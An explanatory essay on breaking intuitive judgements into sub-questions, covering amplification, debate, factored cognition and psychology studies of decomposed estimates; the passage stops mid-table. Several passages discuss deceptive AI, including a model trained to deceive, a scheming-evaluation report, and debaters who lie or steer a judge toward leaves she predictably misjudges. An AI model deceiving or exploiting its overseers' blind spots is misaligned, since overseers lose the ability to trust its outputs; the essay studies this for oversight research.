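# Breaking intuitive judgements into smaller questions, and where the breaking stops

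## Intuitive judgements, sub-questions and four tests of a decomposition

An intuitive judgement is a verdict that a person reaches quickly and cannot fully explain. For example, a doctor senses that a patient is seriously ill before any test has come back, or an editor finds a manuscript weak by the second page. Such verdicts are usually also holistic, which means the person gives one answer about the whole case without scoring its parts separately. A holistic judgement can be slow, since someone can think for a week and still give a single verdict. Decomposition replaces the original question with several smaller ones and combines their answers into an overall verdict. The doctor might score temperature, pulse and breathing separately and then add up the points.

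Clinicians, examiners and employers have long used procedures of this kind. Researchers who train AI systems have adopted them more recently, because several of their methods depend on people being able to answer small questions about a large piece of work that they cannot reliably judge as a whole. How far people can do this depends partly on what an intuitive judgement is.

### Two accounts of intuition

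The best-known account treats intuition as recognition. In *What Is an "Explanation" of Behavior?* (1992), Herbert Simon described a cook whose friends ask how long a dish should stay in the oven. She answers at once and says that she goes by experience and has no systematic rules. On Simon's analysis, the situation gave her a cue, which is a piece of information about a case that a judge may use, and the cue let her retrieve the answer from memory. Intuition, he wrote, is "nothing more and nothing less than recognition". Like people who recognise a friend in the street but cannot say which features they used, the cook has no conscious access to the process.

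In *We Know More Than We Can Tell*, the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer defines intuition similarly, as a feeling that is based on long experience, appears quickly in consciousness and has a rationale the person is not aware of. A native speaker of English hears at once that "I could not agree to you" is wrong, often without knowing which rule it breaks. Because people learn from experience only where they get feedback, Gigerenzer holds that intuitions are good only within their domain. For example, a tennis professional's feel for the forehand does not help with investments.

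On a different account, "intuition" is a label for results that a person cannot explain, however they arose, and it no longer applies once the person finds an explanation. When people read "5 × 8", the number forty simply appears, and they cannot see the process behind it. Yet hardly anyone would call this intuition, because anyone can justify the answer by adding up five eights. Similarly, a mathematician might feel sure that a conjecture is true and find a short proof two minutes later. Before finding the proof, she would call her belief an intuition. Afterwards she would point to the proof, although it played no part in producing the belief. On this account, there is no separate intuitive mode of thinking, because the process behind nearly every mental step is hidden from the thinker.

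Both accounts fit the cook, but they differ over the multiplication, which looks like a plain case of recognition on Simon's account and like no intuition at all on the other. The difference matters for decomposition. If intuition were a special faculty that only some questions required, one could hope to split a hard question until no remaining step needed it. If the workings of every step are hidden, no amount of splitting will achieve this, and the most one can ask for is small questions whose answers somebody can justify or check. One weakness of the second account is that people can easily explain an answer badly afterwards, sometimes giving reasons other than the ones that led them to it. The mathematician's proof gives others good grounds to accept the conjecture, but it does not report what went on in her head.

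### Why AI training raises the question

Developers shape current AI systems partly by asking people to rate outputs and then training the systems towards what those people preferred. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues write that human judgements enter at every stage, from choosing training data to auditing finished systems. They list "expertise-limited verification" among five bottlenecks in this supervision. The research agenda *Cognitive Science*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, gives the example of a model that writes code for judges who cannot tell from reading it whether it will run. Scale can also make outputs hard to judge. In a 2018 talk, Amanda Askell described an AI system controlling so many industrial robots that she could not have said whether they were doing a good job overall.

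The difficulty varies by task. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) distinguish crisp tasks, where success is verifiable and experts agree, from fuzzy tasks, which lack clear criteria. They count writing among the fuzzy tasks that are still easy to supervise. They worry about fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong, such as deciding what a body of experiments implies about the safety of a new AI model. Gigerenzer's point about feedback suggests that intuition would be a poor guide here, because nobody has spent years judging such work and finding out each time whether the verdict was right.

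AISI uses the term scalable oversight for the general problem of rewarding the right behaviour when people cannot efficiently judge that behaviour themselves. The hope is to reduce a hard problem to easier ones that people can judge reliably. In Askell's example, the large question about the robots is replaced by many questions of the form "if this robot makes this small movement, will this small result follow?", which a person can check. Amplification and debate are both schemes built on this hope. In amplification, a person answers hard questions by delegating sub-questions to AI assistants, and a new AI learns from the result. In debate, two AI systems argue and a person judges, usually by examining one disputed point. The research organisation Ought uses the name *Factored Cognition* for the underlying idea of splitting a large piece of thinking into many small and mostly independent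 tasks, each done by someone who does not see the whole.

### A research report, taken apart

Suppose an AI system has written a forty-page research report in which it concludes that a new AI model is not scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden objective). The main evidence is an experiment on a smaller model that researchers had trained to deceive. A reader finishes the report and judges it trustworthy, but when asked why, she can only say that it reads like careful work.

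One way to split her question is into these three:

- Do the cited papers exist?
- Do the data support the claim?
- How relevant is this experiment to the conclusion?

Anyone with access to a library catalogue can check whether the papers exist, and two people who disagree can search again. The question about the data is mixed, so it helps to split it further. Does the figure in the report match the figure in the paper? Did the experiment include enough cases? Would the result survive another reasonable way of analysing the numbers? Answering the first only requires comparing two pages, while the last needs someone who knows statistics.

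The relevance question comes from Bowkis and colleagues, who use a version of it to show that splitting a fuzzy task leaves some fuzzy pieces. The reader cannot look up how much an experiment on a small model deliberately trained to deceive reveals about a large model that nobody trained to deceive. She can try to split the question again by asking whether the two models share a design or were trained in similar ways. But then she has to decide how much weight to give a shared design, which requires the judgement she was trying to remove.

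A leaf question is one that someone answers directly and does not split further. The name comes from drawing the procedure as a tree, with the original question at the root. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* models human judges as a source of answers consulted at the leaves, and allows for answers that are noisy or systematically wrong. Asking several times averages out noise but does not remove a systematic error. A question is a leaf only because somebody stopped splitting it, either because the answer was now easy or because nobody knew how to go on. If the reader answers "fairly relevant" and cannot say what produced that answer, her answer is opaque.

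Her three answers still do not amount to a verdict. For that she needs a combination rule, which turns the answers to the sub-questions into one answer, and her choice of rule can settle the outcome. Say that she puts the probability that the papers exist at 0.99, the probability that the data support the claim at 0.9, and the probability that the experiment is relevant enough to carry the conclusion at 0.6. If the report is trustworthy only when all three hold, and if the three are independent of one another, she should multiply:

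0.99 × 0.9 × 0.6 ≈ 0.53

If she treats the numbers as scores and averages them, she gets 0.83. A reader who accepts reports above 0.7 would reject this one under the first rule and accept it under the second, even though every leaf answer is the same. Real grading has the same sensitivity. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (2026) found that when AI graders compared essays criterion by criterion, a strict rule based on dominance across the criteria was highly sensitive to disagreement on any one of them.

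The assumption of independence can fail too. Correlated errors tend to go in the same direction, so combining the answers does not cancel them out. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers, each with some evidence that a new model is not scheming, all resting on one unproven theory of how AI systems behave. The papers look very reassuring if treated as ten independent findings, but if the theory is wrong, they all fail. The reader of the report runs a similar, smaller risk, since the polished prose that won her over may bias all her answers.

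Bowkis and colleagues consider a decomposition useful, even if it still has a fuzzy leaf in it, as long as each piece is easier to judge correctly than the whole. They call it an open question whether this holds for AI safety research. Their condition is weaker and more sensible than requiring the removal of all judgement, but the relevance question has to meet it as well as the lookups, because correct citations will not fix the reader's verdict if she gets the relevance wrong.

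### Unable to explain, or impossible to break down

A question can have parts even when the person judging it cannot say how they reached their answer. Baseball outfielders catch high balls by what Gigerenzer calls the gaze heuristic. Roughly, the player watches the ball and runs so that the angle of gaze stays constant. Players do this without being fully aware of it, but researchers worked out the rule, and coaches can now teach it to beginners. Similarly, linguists can state grammatical rules that speakers follow but cannot name. Simon made the same point about expert intuition in general. Experts have no access to the process of recognition, yet a computer program made of "if this cue, then that action" rules can carry it out.

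The claim that a judge cannot explain a judgement is different from the claim that nobody could break it down. A conversation with the judge is enough evidence for the first. The second covers every possible analyst and every possible set of sub-questions, so no number of failed attempts quite proves it. For oversight, it also matters in practice whether anyone can break the judgement down into pieces that people can answer. Bowkis and colleagues mention the task of telling whether a picture contains a bus, which people do easily without being able to specify what makes the answer correct. A program can also do it, through long chains of arithmetic on the brightness of points in the image. That is a decomposition of a sort, but a person would find those sums harder than the original question, so the unsplit judgement is the better leaf in this case.

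### Four tests

People who call a decomposition good may have any of several virtues in mind. Four of them recur in the research.

| Test | What it measures | What one needs to apply it |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | How closely the recombined answer matches the judge's own holistic verdict | The judge's verdict on the whole, given separately |
| Accuracy | How close an answer is to the truth | Cases in which someone knows the truth |
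| Consistency | How far different judges, or one judge on two occasions, give the same answer to the same case | A second judge or a second sitting |
| Checkability | Whether someone else can verify each step without redoing the whole judgement | An outsider and a record of the steps |

The research report shows how a decomposition can pass some of these tests and fail others. Suppose the reader drops the question about relevance and checks only that the papers exist and that the report quotes their figures correctly. Two readers will now agree almost every time, so the procedure is highly consistent, and a third can verify each step in minutes, so it is highly checkable. But readers using it will also approve a report that quotes real papers correctly and draws a conclusion they do nothing to support, which is a failure of accuracy. If the reader would have noticed the gap on reading the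 whole report, it is also a failure of fidelity.

Fidelity and accuracy can conflict. Suppose that she trusted the report and the lookup then shows that two of the cited papers do not exist. The recombined answer is now "not trustworthy", and the exercise is useful because this contradicts her first verdict. If a good first impression instead biases her answers to every sub-question, the recombined answer can match her overall verdict perfectly while both are wrong. High fidelity is therefore a good aim when the purpose is to capture what a person values, but a doubtful one when her overall verdict is in question. Agreement between readers also does not make an answer checkable. Two readers may both call the experiment "highly relevant", but a third can verify this only by judging the relevance afresh.

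Accuracy is the hardest of the four to measure, because fuzzy questions rarely have known answers. Discussing experiments on human judges, Askell asked for questions with both a verifiable answer and a plausible false one. Without a plausible false answer, people would seem to be good judges only because the questions were obvious.

Experiments on grading AI-written reports show the same divergence. In *DEER*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2025) check sources claim by claim against the cited documents, much like the lookup questions above. They assess the quality of the report separately, because they hold that it requires judging the whole document. They had five language models grade the quality of 45 reports and compared the grades with those of human experts. When the models scored separate dimensions of quality instead of giving one overall verdict, their agreement with the experts on pairs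 of reports rose from 0.68 to 0.77, but their agreement with one another fell from 0.46 to 0.32 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. If the experts' grades are treated as the truth, accuracy rose and consistency fell. The rise in accuracy is less certain than the fall in consistency, because the models' correlation with the experts' scores rose only from 0.63 to 0.66. Splitting quality further, into a rubric (a list of separately scored criteria) of 101 items, changed little. Agreement with the experts and agreement between the models both improved clearly, to 0.84 and 0.55, only when experts wrote guidance for each task on what a good report should contain.

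Consistency also varies between sub-questions. For *BrainTRACE* (2026), a test of how AI systems reason about brain scans, two human reviewers rated the systems' answers at six successive steps. Their agreement, measured by weighted kappa (where 0 is again chance and 1 is perfect agreement), was 0.86 on the first step and 0.31 on the last, which asks for a synthesis of the findings. The study covered only sixty steps in all, so the figures for each step are rough, but low agreement on the synthesis is what the research-report example would suggest.

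Narrower questions do not always make people agree more. In *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (2026), two people compared twenty pairs of AI-written reports. Their agreement was 0.30 on which report they preferred overall, 0.28 on which had more strategic depth, and −0.18, worse than chance, on which was more concise. Twenty pairs are too few to rank the three questions by difficulty, but the results give some reason to doubt that a criterion is easy to apply just because it has a short name.

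## How amplification and debate split a question, and the step they leave whole

The reader of the research report chose her own sub-questions, answered them and combined the answers. In amplification, AI assistants answer the sub-questions. In debate, AI systems also choose which part of the question to examine, and the person judges only the final point the debate reaches.

### Amplification

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed amplification for tasks "beyond human scale", where a person can neither demonstrate good behaviour nor recognise it. One of their examples is choosing between two designs for a city's transit system. A person asks an AI system which design would be more useful, then which would cost less, then what could go wrong with each. The person can choose each sub-question based on the earlier answers.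 After the last answer, the person decides which design is better.

X then learns to give in one step the answer that H reached with help. This makes X a better assistant, so H can now answer somewhat harder questions, and X learns from those in turn. In idealised form, the procedure is a recursion:

- Level 0: H answers alone.
- Level n + 1: H answers with the help of assistants that each perform at level n.

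At level 1, the assistants are as good as H working alone, and at level 2 they are as good as H working with level-1 assistants. If everyone asks two sub-questions, level n corresponds to a tree of 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1 people, or about 10³⁰ people at level 99. Nobody has to assemble these people, because at each level a model learns to imitate a person working with the model from the level below. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) defines the basic version, imitative amplification, as repeatedly training a model to imitate a person who has access to that same model.

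To need less of H's time, Christiano and colleagues train a second model on records of H's decisions and use it in place of H to generate most of the training examples. X learns only from questions and final answers, so it may solve the problem in a completely different way from the tree, including by shortcuts that treat the problem as a whole. This limits how well people can check amplification's results. They can inspect the steps that produced the training examples, but the finished system gives its answers without those steps.

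The experiments in the paper used five kinds of puzzle. In one, a table sends each of 64 items to another item, and X must work out where an item ends up after many moves. A question about 2k moves splits into two questions about k moves, with the second starting where the first ends. X learned the puzzles almost as fast as a system trained on the correct answers. It needed only 6,000 to 24,000 demonstrations of how to split a question, while the other system needed tens of millions of correct answers. But a hand-written program played the part of H, so, as Christiano and colleagues point out, the results do not show whether people can decompose interesting real-world tasks.

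### Debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a zero-sum game in which two AI systems each answer a question, then take turns making short statements. A human judge then decides which system gave the most true, useful information. The proposal rests on the claim that lying in this game is harder than refuting a lie.

Suppose the question is where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. The judge prefers Bali until Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The possible arguments and replies form an enormous tree, and the debate follows only one path through it, so Alice and Bob never discuss the beaches, the weather or Hawaii. If both sides always make their best move, that path is evidence about the whole tree, much as one game between two strong Go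 players is evidence about which opening was better.

Counting prime numbers shows the mechanism more exactly. There are 25 primes up to 100, but suppose Alice claims there are 26. She must also give a count for each half of the range, and the counts must add up to 26. If she gives the correct 15 for the numbers up to 50, she has to claim 11 for the rest, where there are only 10. Bob points to the upper half, she splits it again, and after at most seven halvings her claim is about a single number, perhaps that 91 is prime. The judge only has to check a few additions and notice that 91 is 7 × 13.

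Irving and colleagues generalise this with a result from complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require. "Polynomial" here means that the requirement grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A judge who works in polynomial time can solve the problems in the class P alone. If one AI system proposes solutions and the judge checks them, they can solve those in NP. With a debate of polynomially many turns, they can solve everything in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve in a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. In symbols, Alice wins if

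∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1,

or in words, if she has an opening statement x₀ such that, whatever Bob replies, she has a further statement, and so on, until the judge H accepts her side of question q.

The judge in this theorem is an algorithm that makes no mistakes, and it can be a different algorithm for each problem. The debaters play optimally, however much computing that takes. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) relaxes the demand on the debaters with protocols in which the side arguing for the correct answer has the higher expected payoff even when its computing time is limited. The judge is still a program. Irving and colleagues present their result as an analogy and doubt whether people meet its conditions. For example, people tend to judge an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion, and a debate can end on a premise that both debaters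 accept and the judge does not.

Their own experiment also used a program as judge. It had to recognise handwritten digits from six pixels, and was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were chosen at random. When an honest debater and a liar took turns revealing pixels, the honest one won on 88.9% of the images. This fell to 74.4% when the liar did not have to name a false digit in advance, which suggests that much of debate's benefit comes from committing each side to a definite claim. However, neither debater could lie about a pixel, whereas debaters using ordinary language can make false statements.

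### The factored cognition hypothesis

Amplification and debate both depend on some version of the factored cognition hypothesis, which is roughly that people can carry out any task by splitting it repeatedly until each piece is small enough for one person to do. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah distinguished two versions in the comments on Abram Demski's essay *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*. On the strong version, a person can either answer a question correctly or find sub-questions whose answers let them do so. The weak version requires only that a suitable tree of sub-questions exists and that a person who is shown it can verify each step.

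Amplification needs the strong version because H has to come up with the sub-questions. The weak version can be enough for debate, but the debaters must then be capable enough to find the tree. The difference is large in mathematics. To prove that there are infinitely many primes, it helps to ask whether, given any finite list of primes, you can construct a prime that is not on it. If you multiply the listed primes together and add 1, no prime on the list divides the result. Most people can follow this, but someone who has never seen the proof might not think of the question.

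The weak version has a formal counterpart for an idealised debate. Each statement has a difficulty for a given judge, on a scale where 1 marks the hardest statement that the judge can verify. An explanation of a statement is a list of other statements, together with the claim that they jointly imply it. The first debater gives an answer and explains it. The second picks any item in the explanation, the first explains that item, and so on until the first debater stops and the judge tries to verify the last statement. The second debater will head for the hardest statement in the tree, so the first should choose the tree whose hardest endpoint is as easy as possible. The hypothesis is that for every question in a given set,

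min over trees (max over paths (difficulty of the final statement)) ≤ 1.

Another way to describe the questions this game can handle leaves out the debaters. It starts with a collection of all the statements the judge can verify directly, then repeatedly adds every statement that the collection explains. The game can handle a question exactly when its correct answer eventually enters the collection. The proof covers only a first debater who tells the truth, and it leaves open whether a liar could also win.

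Because the formula takes the maximum over paths, easy leaves do not make up for a hard one. In the research report example, the second debater would ignore the lookups and go straight to whether the experiment is relevant. If nobody can explain its relevance in simpler terms, the whole debate is as hard as the relevance question.

### The step that stays whole

Amplification does not split the last step, in which H turns the sub-answers into an answer. Suppose one transit design is cheaper and the other serves poor districts better. As Christiano and colleagues acknowledge, H must then make value judgements, such as which risks to accept. H could ask an assistant how to weigh cost against coverage, but the reply would be another sub-answer, and H would still have to decide what to do with it.

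In debate, the judge takes the unsplit step by accepting or rejecting the final statement. The judge may be unable to say what produced this verdict, which leaves the procedure with an opaque answer. Combining evidence is also a problem, because many judgements draw on several lines of evidence, whereas a debate explores only one, as Irving and colleagues note. Their remedy is for one debater to summarise all the evidence and for the other to challenge any part of the summary. This works perfectly when the parts combine by something as simple as addition, as in the prime-counting game. A judge cannot use addition to check whether five weak reasons outweigh one strong one, and Irving and colleagues are not sure that their remedy works in general.

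Both amplification and debate therefore still need holistic judgements, and how reliable these must be depends on how many of them the answer relies on.

### When one leaf in a hundred is wrong

Suppose that an answer rests on 100 leaf questions, that all of them must be right, and that each is wrong 1% of the time, independently of the others. The probability that the whole is right is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

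The error rate per leaf would have to fall to about one in a thousand for the whole to be right nine times out of ten. Christiano and colleagues saw a mild form of this effect in their puzzle experiments, where accuracy dropped slightly with each extra level of depth because H needed several correct answers from the level below.

The calculation rests on the pessimistic assumption that one wrong leaf ruins the whole answer. If the combination rule is an average or a majority vote, a few errors may do little harm. H can also ask for the same fact in two ways and withhold an answer when the replies conflict, as the program standing in for H did in some of the puzzles. Correlated errors tend to fall on the same cases, so more than 37% of the answers will be entirely right, but asking again will catch fewer of the mistakes.

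Debate tries to avoid the problem by having the judge answer one leaf question instead of 100. If she slips at random 1% of the time, and the debaters have led her to the leaf that matters, the verdict is wrong about 1% of the time. But suppose there are 1% of statements that she always gets wrong. A tree with 100 leaves then has about a 63% chance of containing at least one of them, and a debater who knows her well can steer towards it. An honest opponent who anticipates this can try to build the argument out of other statements, if there are any. Examining one path therefore protects against random slips much better than against predictable ones. It also relies on the opponent to find the bad leaf, which is difficult if a liar has hidden the flaw well.

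### Answers that arrive all at once

Some answers seem to have no parts. Shah's example is the Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan, who could solve very hard problems immediately. By Shah's account, when asked how, Ramanujan said that he had asked himself what the answer should be, saw that it should be a continued fraction, asked himself which one, and knew. This hardly looks like a problem that many people could have solved by each working on a small piece.

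One reply builds on the view that the process behind nearly every mental step is hidden from the thinker. Everyone has a stock of cognitive primitives, operations that seem to the person to take a single step. For most people, 5 × 8 is one of them. For a programmer, 2¹⁰ = 1,024 may be another, while most other people have to reach it by repeated doubling. A chess master has primitives that turn a position into a sense of who is winning. On this view, Ramanujan had larger primitives than other people, not a separate faculty.

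Even splitting a problem depends on primitives. When someone multiplies 12 by 17 in their head, "10 × 17" may come to mind first, then "2 × 17", then "170 + 34". The first thought is a smaller problem, and the person has no more insight into where it came from than into where "forty" comes from.

If this is right, intuition is no special obstacle to factored cognition, but it still limits amplification. People acquire large primitives through years of practice, and in amplification each person works on a piece for a few minutes, using only the primitives they already have. Debate has less of a problem, because the judge does not need Ramanujan's primitives if a debater can break the proof into steps that she can follow. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* (2019), Irving said that he did not expect "magic in decision making". If a very smart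 person had a better answer, he would expect them to be able to explain their reasoning to him, though he allowed that the explanation might differ from the process that had produced the answer. That difference is harmless for a proof, but when the answer is a judgement of relevance or quality, a plausible explanation is much weaker evidence that the answer is right.

### What short tasks lose

How much knowledge a person can apply to a piece also depends on how much of the problem they see. William Saunders's *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* is part of a discussion that distinguishes high-bandwidth from low-bandwidth oversight. A high-bandwidth overseer sees a lot of material at once, perhaps a whole document, and can use everything they know, while a low-bandwidth overseer sees only a short message. Short messages leave less room for text that manipulates the overseer,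 and they make the overseer's work easier to automate.

An overseer who sees only small pieces of a task can't make full use of her implicit knowledge. A good translator reads whole sentences in context, using a feel for both languages that she could not write down. If she sees only a few words at a time, she will translate less well, and Christiano accepts this. Someone would have to replace her feel with explicit steps, for instance by working out the meaning of a sentence from the meanings of all the pairs of phrases in it. This would take absurdly long, but supporters of factored cognition do not mind in principle, because a model could learn to imitate the result without going through the steps. They would still have to find steps that give the right meaning, which is harder than translating the sentence.

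A bad split can also change the question without anyone noticing. Suppose an assistant works out what its user wants it to do by asking first what the user's values are and then which action is best according to those values. The first answer will only approximate the user's values, and the second step will look for the action that scores highest on that approximation, which may be one the user would hate. Each sub-question is sensible, so someone who sees only one of them has no reason to object.

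A further objection is that when people think about a hard problem for months, each answer helps them ask a better next question. In a crude model, each answered question increases understanding by a fixed fraction c, so t questions multiply it by (1 + c)ᵗ. With c at 10%, ten questions multiply it by about 2.6 and a hundred by nearly 14,000. A person with an hour for one node of the tree can ask only a few questions. They can ask an assistant which question to ask next, but the assistant does not share the understanding they have built up. In amplification's defence, a tree of 10³⁰ people would not have to think as one person does, and could try a vast number of splits, including bad ones. Nobody has measured c, so the model shows only that the objection could be serious. Experiments with people who each see a small part of a problem test it more directly.

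### Debate without a full decomposition

*Debate Minus Factored Cognition* argues for debate without assuming that every correct answer has a tree of checkable steps. Demski conjectures that if a proposal is bad by our own standards, someone could explain to us why. He calls such an explanation a defeater. An AI system could also invent convincing objections to a good proposal, so he also assumes that bad objections have defeaters, and so on at every level. The judge then considers each new contribution on its merits, as though nobody would answer it.

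Demski's scoring rule is meant to reward honesty. A debater gains 1 point for an objection that convinces the judge and loses 2 if the other side then defeats it. If r is the probability of that defeat, the objection scores 1 − 2r on average, and conceding scores 0. A debater therefore does better by objecting when r is below one half and conceding when it is above. The rule encourages honesty if false objections are usually easy to defeat and true ones are not.

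Shah replied that this may fail in the cases that matter. If a clever enough debater can find a convincing reply to anything, including the truth, nothing in the game distinguishes honest from dishonest play, and no scoring rule based on the judge's reactions can make honesty the only stable strategy. Demski largely agreed and conceded that the advantage he had claimed for his scoring rule depended on strange assumptions. He hoped instead that false defeaters, even if they always exist, are much harder to find than true ones. Shah conceded in turn that he had been wrong to think Demski's assumptions implied the weak factored cognition hypothesis.

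Demski's version is attractive for questions like the relevance of an experiment, where a full tree of checkable steps may not exist but a specific flaw might be easy to point out. However, the judge has more to do than in the idealised debate, where she gives only one verdict, on the final statement. In Demski's version she gives a verdict after every contribution, and each time she has to decide whether an objection is convincing without breaking that decision into smaller questions.

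## Splitting estimates of quantities and probabilities

Researchers can test whether splitting improves an answer more easily when the answer is a number than when it is a judgement of relevance. Since the 1970s, psychologists have asked people to estimate quantities whose true value is known, such as the number of car accidents in the United States in a year, and compared direct estimates with estimates built up from parts. They have also studied probabilities, which have to add up correctly even when nobody knows the truth. One of their earliest findings was that the choice of parts can change the answer.

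### Missing branches

A fault tree is a diagram of the ways something can go wrong, with the failure at the root and its possible causes as branches. Engineers use fault trees to estimate how likely a complex system is to fail. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, studied what happens when the tree is incomplete.

Their tree showed why a car might fail to start. One group of experienced mechanics saw seven main branches, including the battery, the ignition, the fuel system, vandalism and "all other problems". They imagined 100 cars that would not start and estimated how many belonged to each branch. A second group saw the tree with three of the branches missing. If those three would have accounted for 40 cars, say, the second group should have put 40 more under "all other problems". That category grew by only about half as much as it should have. People who were not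 mechanics missed even more. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* reports a later experiment in which people who knew more about the subject were again less biased, but still did not adjust fully for what was missing.

Russo and Kolzow tested three explanations in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (1994). People may fail to think of causes that the tree does not show. They may think of them but file them under one of the visible branches, because the categories are ambiguous. Or they may assume that whoever drew the tree included everything important. Russo and Kolzow found that failing to think of missing causes was a broad threat to estimates of this kind, and that ambiguity could make it worse.

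Fischhoff and colleagues also found that a branch seemed more important when they presented it as two branches. Whoever writes the sub-questions can therefore influence the answer without saying anything false. If the list for checking the research report has no question about relevance, adding "is anything else wrong with the report?" would probably fix only part of the problem.

### Naming the parts of an event

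In *Support Theory*, Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler (1994) proposed a general theory of effects like these, in which people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can receive different probabilities. In one experiment, people put the probability that a death in the United States is due to natural causes at 58%. Others judged the components separately and gave 18% for cancer, 22% for heart attacks and 33% for other natural causes. These add up to 73%, although they cover the same deaths.

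In the theory, each description A has a support s(A), the strength of the evidence that the judge sees for it. The judged probability of A rather than its alternative B is

P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

The second assumption is that a broad description usually has less support than its parts have when someone names them. If H consists of H₁ and H₂, then

s(H) ≤ s(H₁ or H₂) ≤ s(H₁) + s(H₂).

Suppose that a student is studying one of four subjects and that the evidence gives each a support of 1. Someone judging the probability that the subject is economics compares "economics" with "not economics". The second description covers three subjects with a combined support of 3, but the person may give it only half of that, or 1.5. They then judge the probability of economics to be 1 / (1 + 1.5) = 40%. If they judge the other three subjects in the same way, the four probabilities add up to 160%.

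Koehler, Brenner and Tversky (1997), in *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment*, ran an experiment much like this with 115 people. Only seven gave probabilities that added up to 100% or less. The totals were higher when the evidence fitted all four academic subjects well. For example, a statistics course is plausible for any social science student, so it raised the probability people gave to every subject, although a rise in one should have meant a fall in another. This is a problem for decomposition, because the total rises further above 100% as each part looks more plausible on the evidence.

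Doctors make the same mistake. Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, described a young woman with abdominal pain to 59 hospital doctors. Half of the doctors gave probabilities for gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The others had a longer list that also named appendicitis and two other conditions. The first group gave "none of the above" 50% on average, whereas the second gave the three added conditions and "none of the above" a total of 69%. The average probability of gastroenteritis was 31% in the first group and 16% in the second, although both had read the same description of the patient.

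The effect also appears when there is nothing to forget, so it cannot be due only to the longer list reminding the doctors of conditions they had overlooked. In another experiment, 52 physicians read about a man who had just had a heart attack. Each judged the probability of one of four outcomes: that he would die in hospital, die within a year of leaving, live for between one and ten years, or live longer than that. The average probabilities were 14%, 26%, 55% and 69%, which add up to 164%. When medical students judged only whether the patient would survive his stay in hospital or die during it, the two averages added up to 99%. So the physicians gave too little weight to the alternatives that the question lumped together, rather than simply exaggerating the probability of whatever outcome they were asked about.

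The wording also affected what medical students recommended. Redelmeier and colleagues described a patient with a fever and headache to 148 students and said that many diagnoses were possible. When the description named only sinusitis as an example, 20% of the students recommended a brain scan, compared with 32% when it also named four conditions more serious than sinusitis.

Naming the parts of a category does not always raise its judged probability, which makes the effect harder to correct for. Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues (2004), in *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment*, found that naming typical examples had no effect and naming unusual ones lowered the judged probability. A later paper, *Diversity Effects in Probability Judgment*, gives the example of death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis, or any other disease", which people judge less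 likely than death from "a disease". The suggested reason is that people interpret a category through its typical members, so a list of unusual examples makes them think of the wrong cases. Macchi, Osherson and Krantz, in *A note on superadditive probability judgment*, also report conditions in which the probabilities people give to the parts add up to less than 100%.

The longer list may well have reminded doctors of real possibilities, so these results don't show that the broad question gives the better answer. Redelmeier and colleagues recommend breaking up broad categories and comparing possibilities at a similar level of detail. However, their physicians overestimated all four outcomes after the heart attack compared with published frequencies, so judging each part separately did not make the estimates accurate. Finding out when splitting makes estimates more accurate requires questions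 with known answers.

### Estimating large numbers

Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975), in *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, asked 151 students questions such as how many packs of Polaroid colour film Americans used in 1970. Half the students answered directly. The others estimated the population, the average family size, the percentage of families with a camera, the percentage of those with a Polaroid, the number of packs each owner used and the percentage that were colour. Someone who answers 200 million, 4, 60%, 25%, 8 and 80% has estimated 48 million packs without having to think about how much film a country uses. The true figure was 51 million.

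Armstrong and colleagues measured accuracy with an error ratio, which divides the larger of the estimate and the true value by the smaller. A perfect estimate scores 1. If the true value is 10, estimates of 2 and 50 both score 5.

Splitting helped most on the questions that the students knew least about. They could already estimate the number of American families to within a factor of about 1.3, and splitting made almost no difference there. For the pounds of tobacco produced in the country, splitting cut the median error ratio from 103 to 2.1 in one group of students, from 18 to 7.4 in a second and from 9.0 to 5.7 in a third. The hardest question was how many postcards Philadelphia students had sent in for a chewing-gum contest. Splitting cut the ratio from 831 to 148 in one group and from 351 to 185 in another, but the estimates were still useless. Across all the questions and groups, the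 split version did worse in only one of 13 comparisons.

The researchers wrote the sub-questions themselves, without knowing the answers, and chose parts that people were likely to know something about. They also asked 11 students to split two of the problems on their own. These students did worse on both problems than 11 who were given a ready-made split, although the groups were too small to conclude much from the difference. The students who answered directly could also have split the questions, but few of them wrote down any calculations. This matters for the two versions of the factored cognition hypothesis, because people who can use a good split may not be able to find one.

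In 1988, MacGregor, Lichtenstein and Slovic found similar gains with questions such as the value of the cars the United States imported in a year. But MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) reanalysed those data in *Judgmental Decomposition* and found that the gains depended on the kind of question. On six questions with very large answers that people disagreed about, the typical error ratio was 99 for direct estimates and 3.0 for split ones. On five questions with smaller answers and little disagreement, it was 1.8 for direct estimates and 2.3 for split ones. These ratios compare a group's average estimate with the truth, so they understate how far off a single person would be.

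MacGregor and Armstrong then ran a larger experiment in which 280 people made 1,078 estimates on ten problems. The last two columns of the table give the average error ratio for individuals.

| Quantity (for the US unless stated) | True value | Direct | Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circumference of a 50-cent coin, in inches | 3.71 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Presidents so far | 41 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Immigrants from Argentina per year | 2,800 | 4.9 | 47 |
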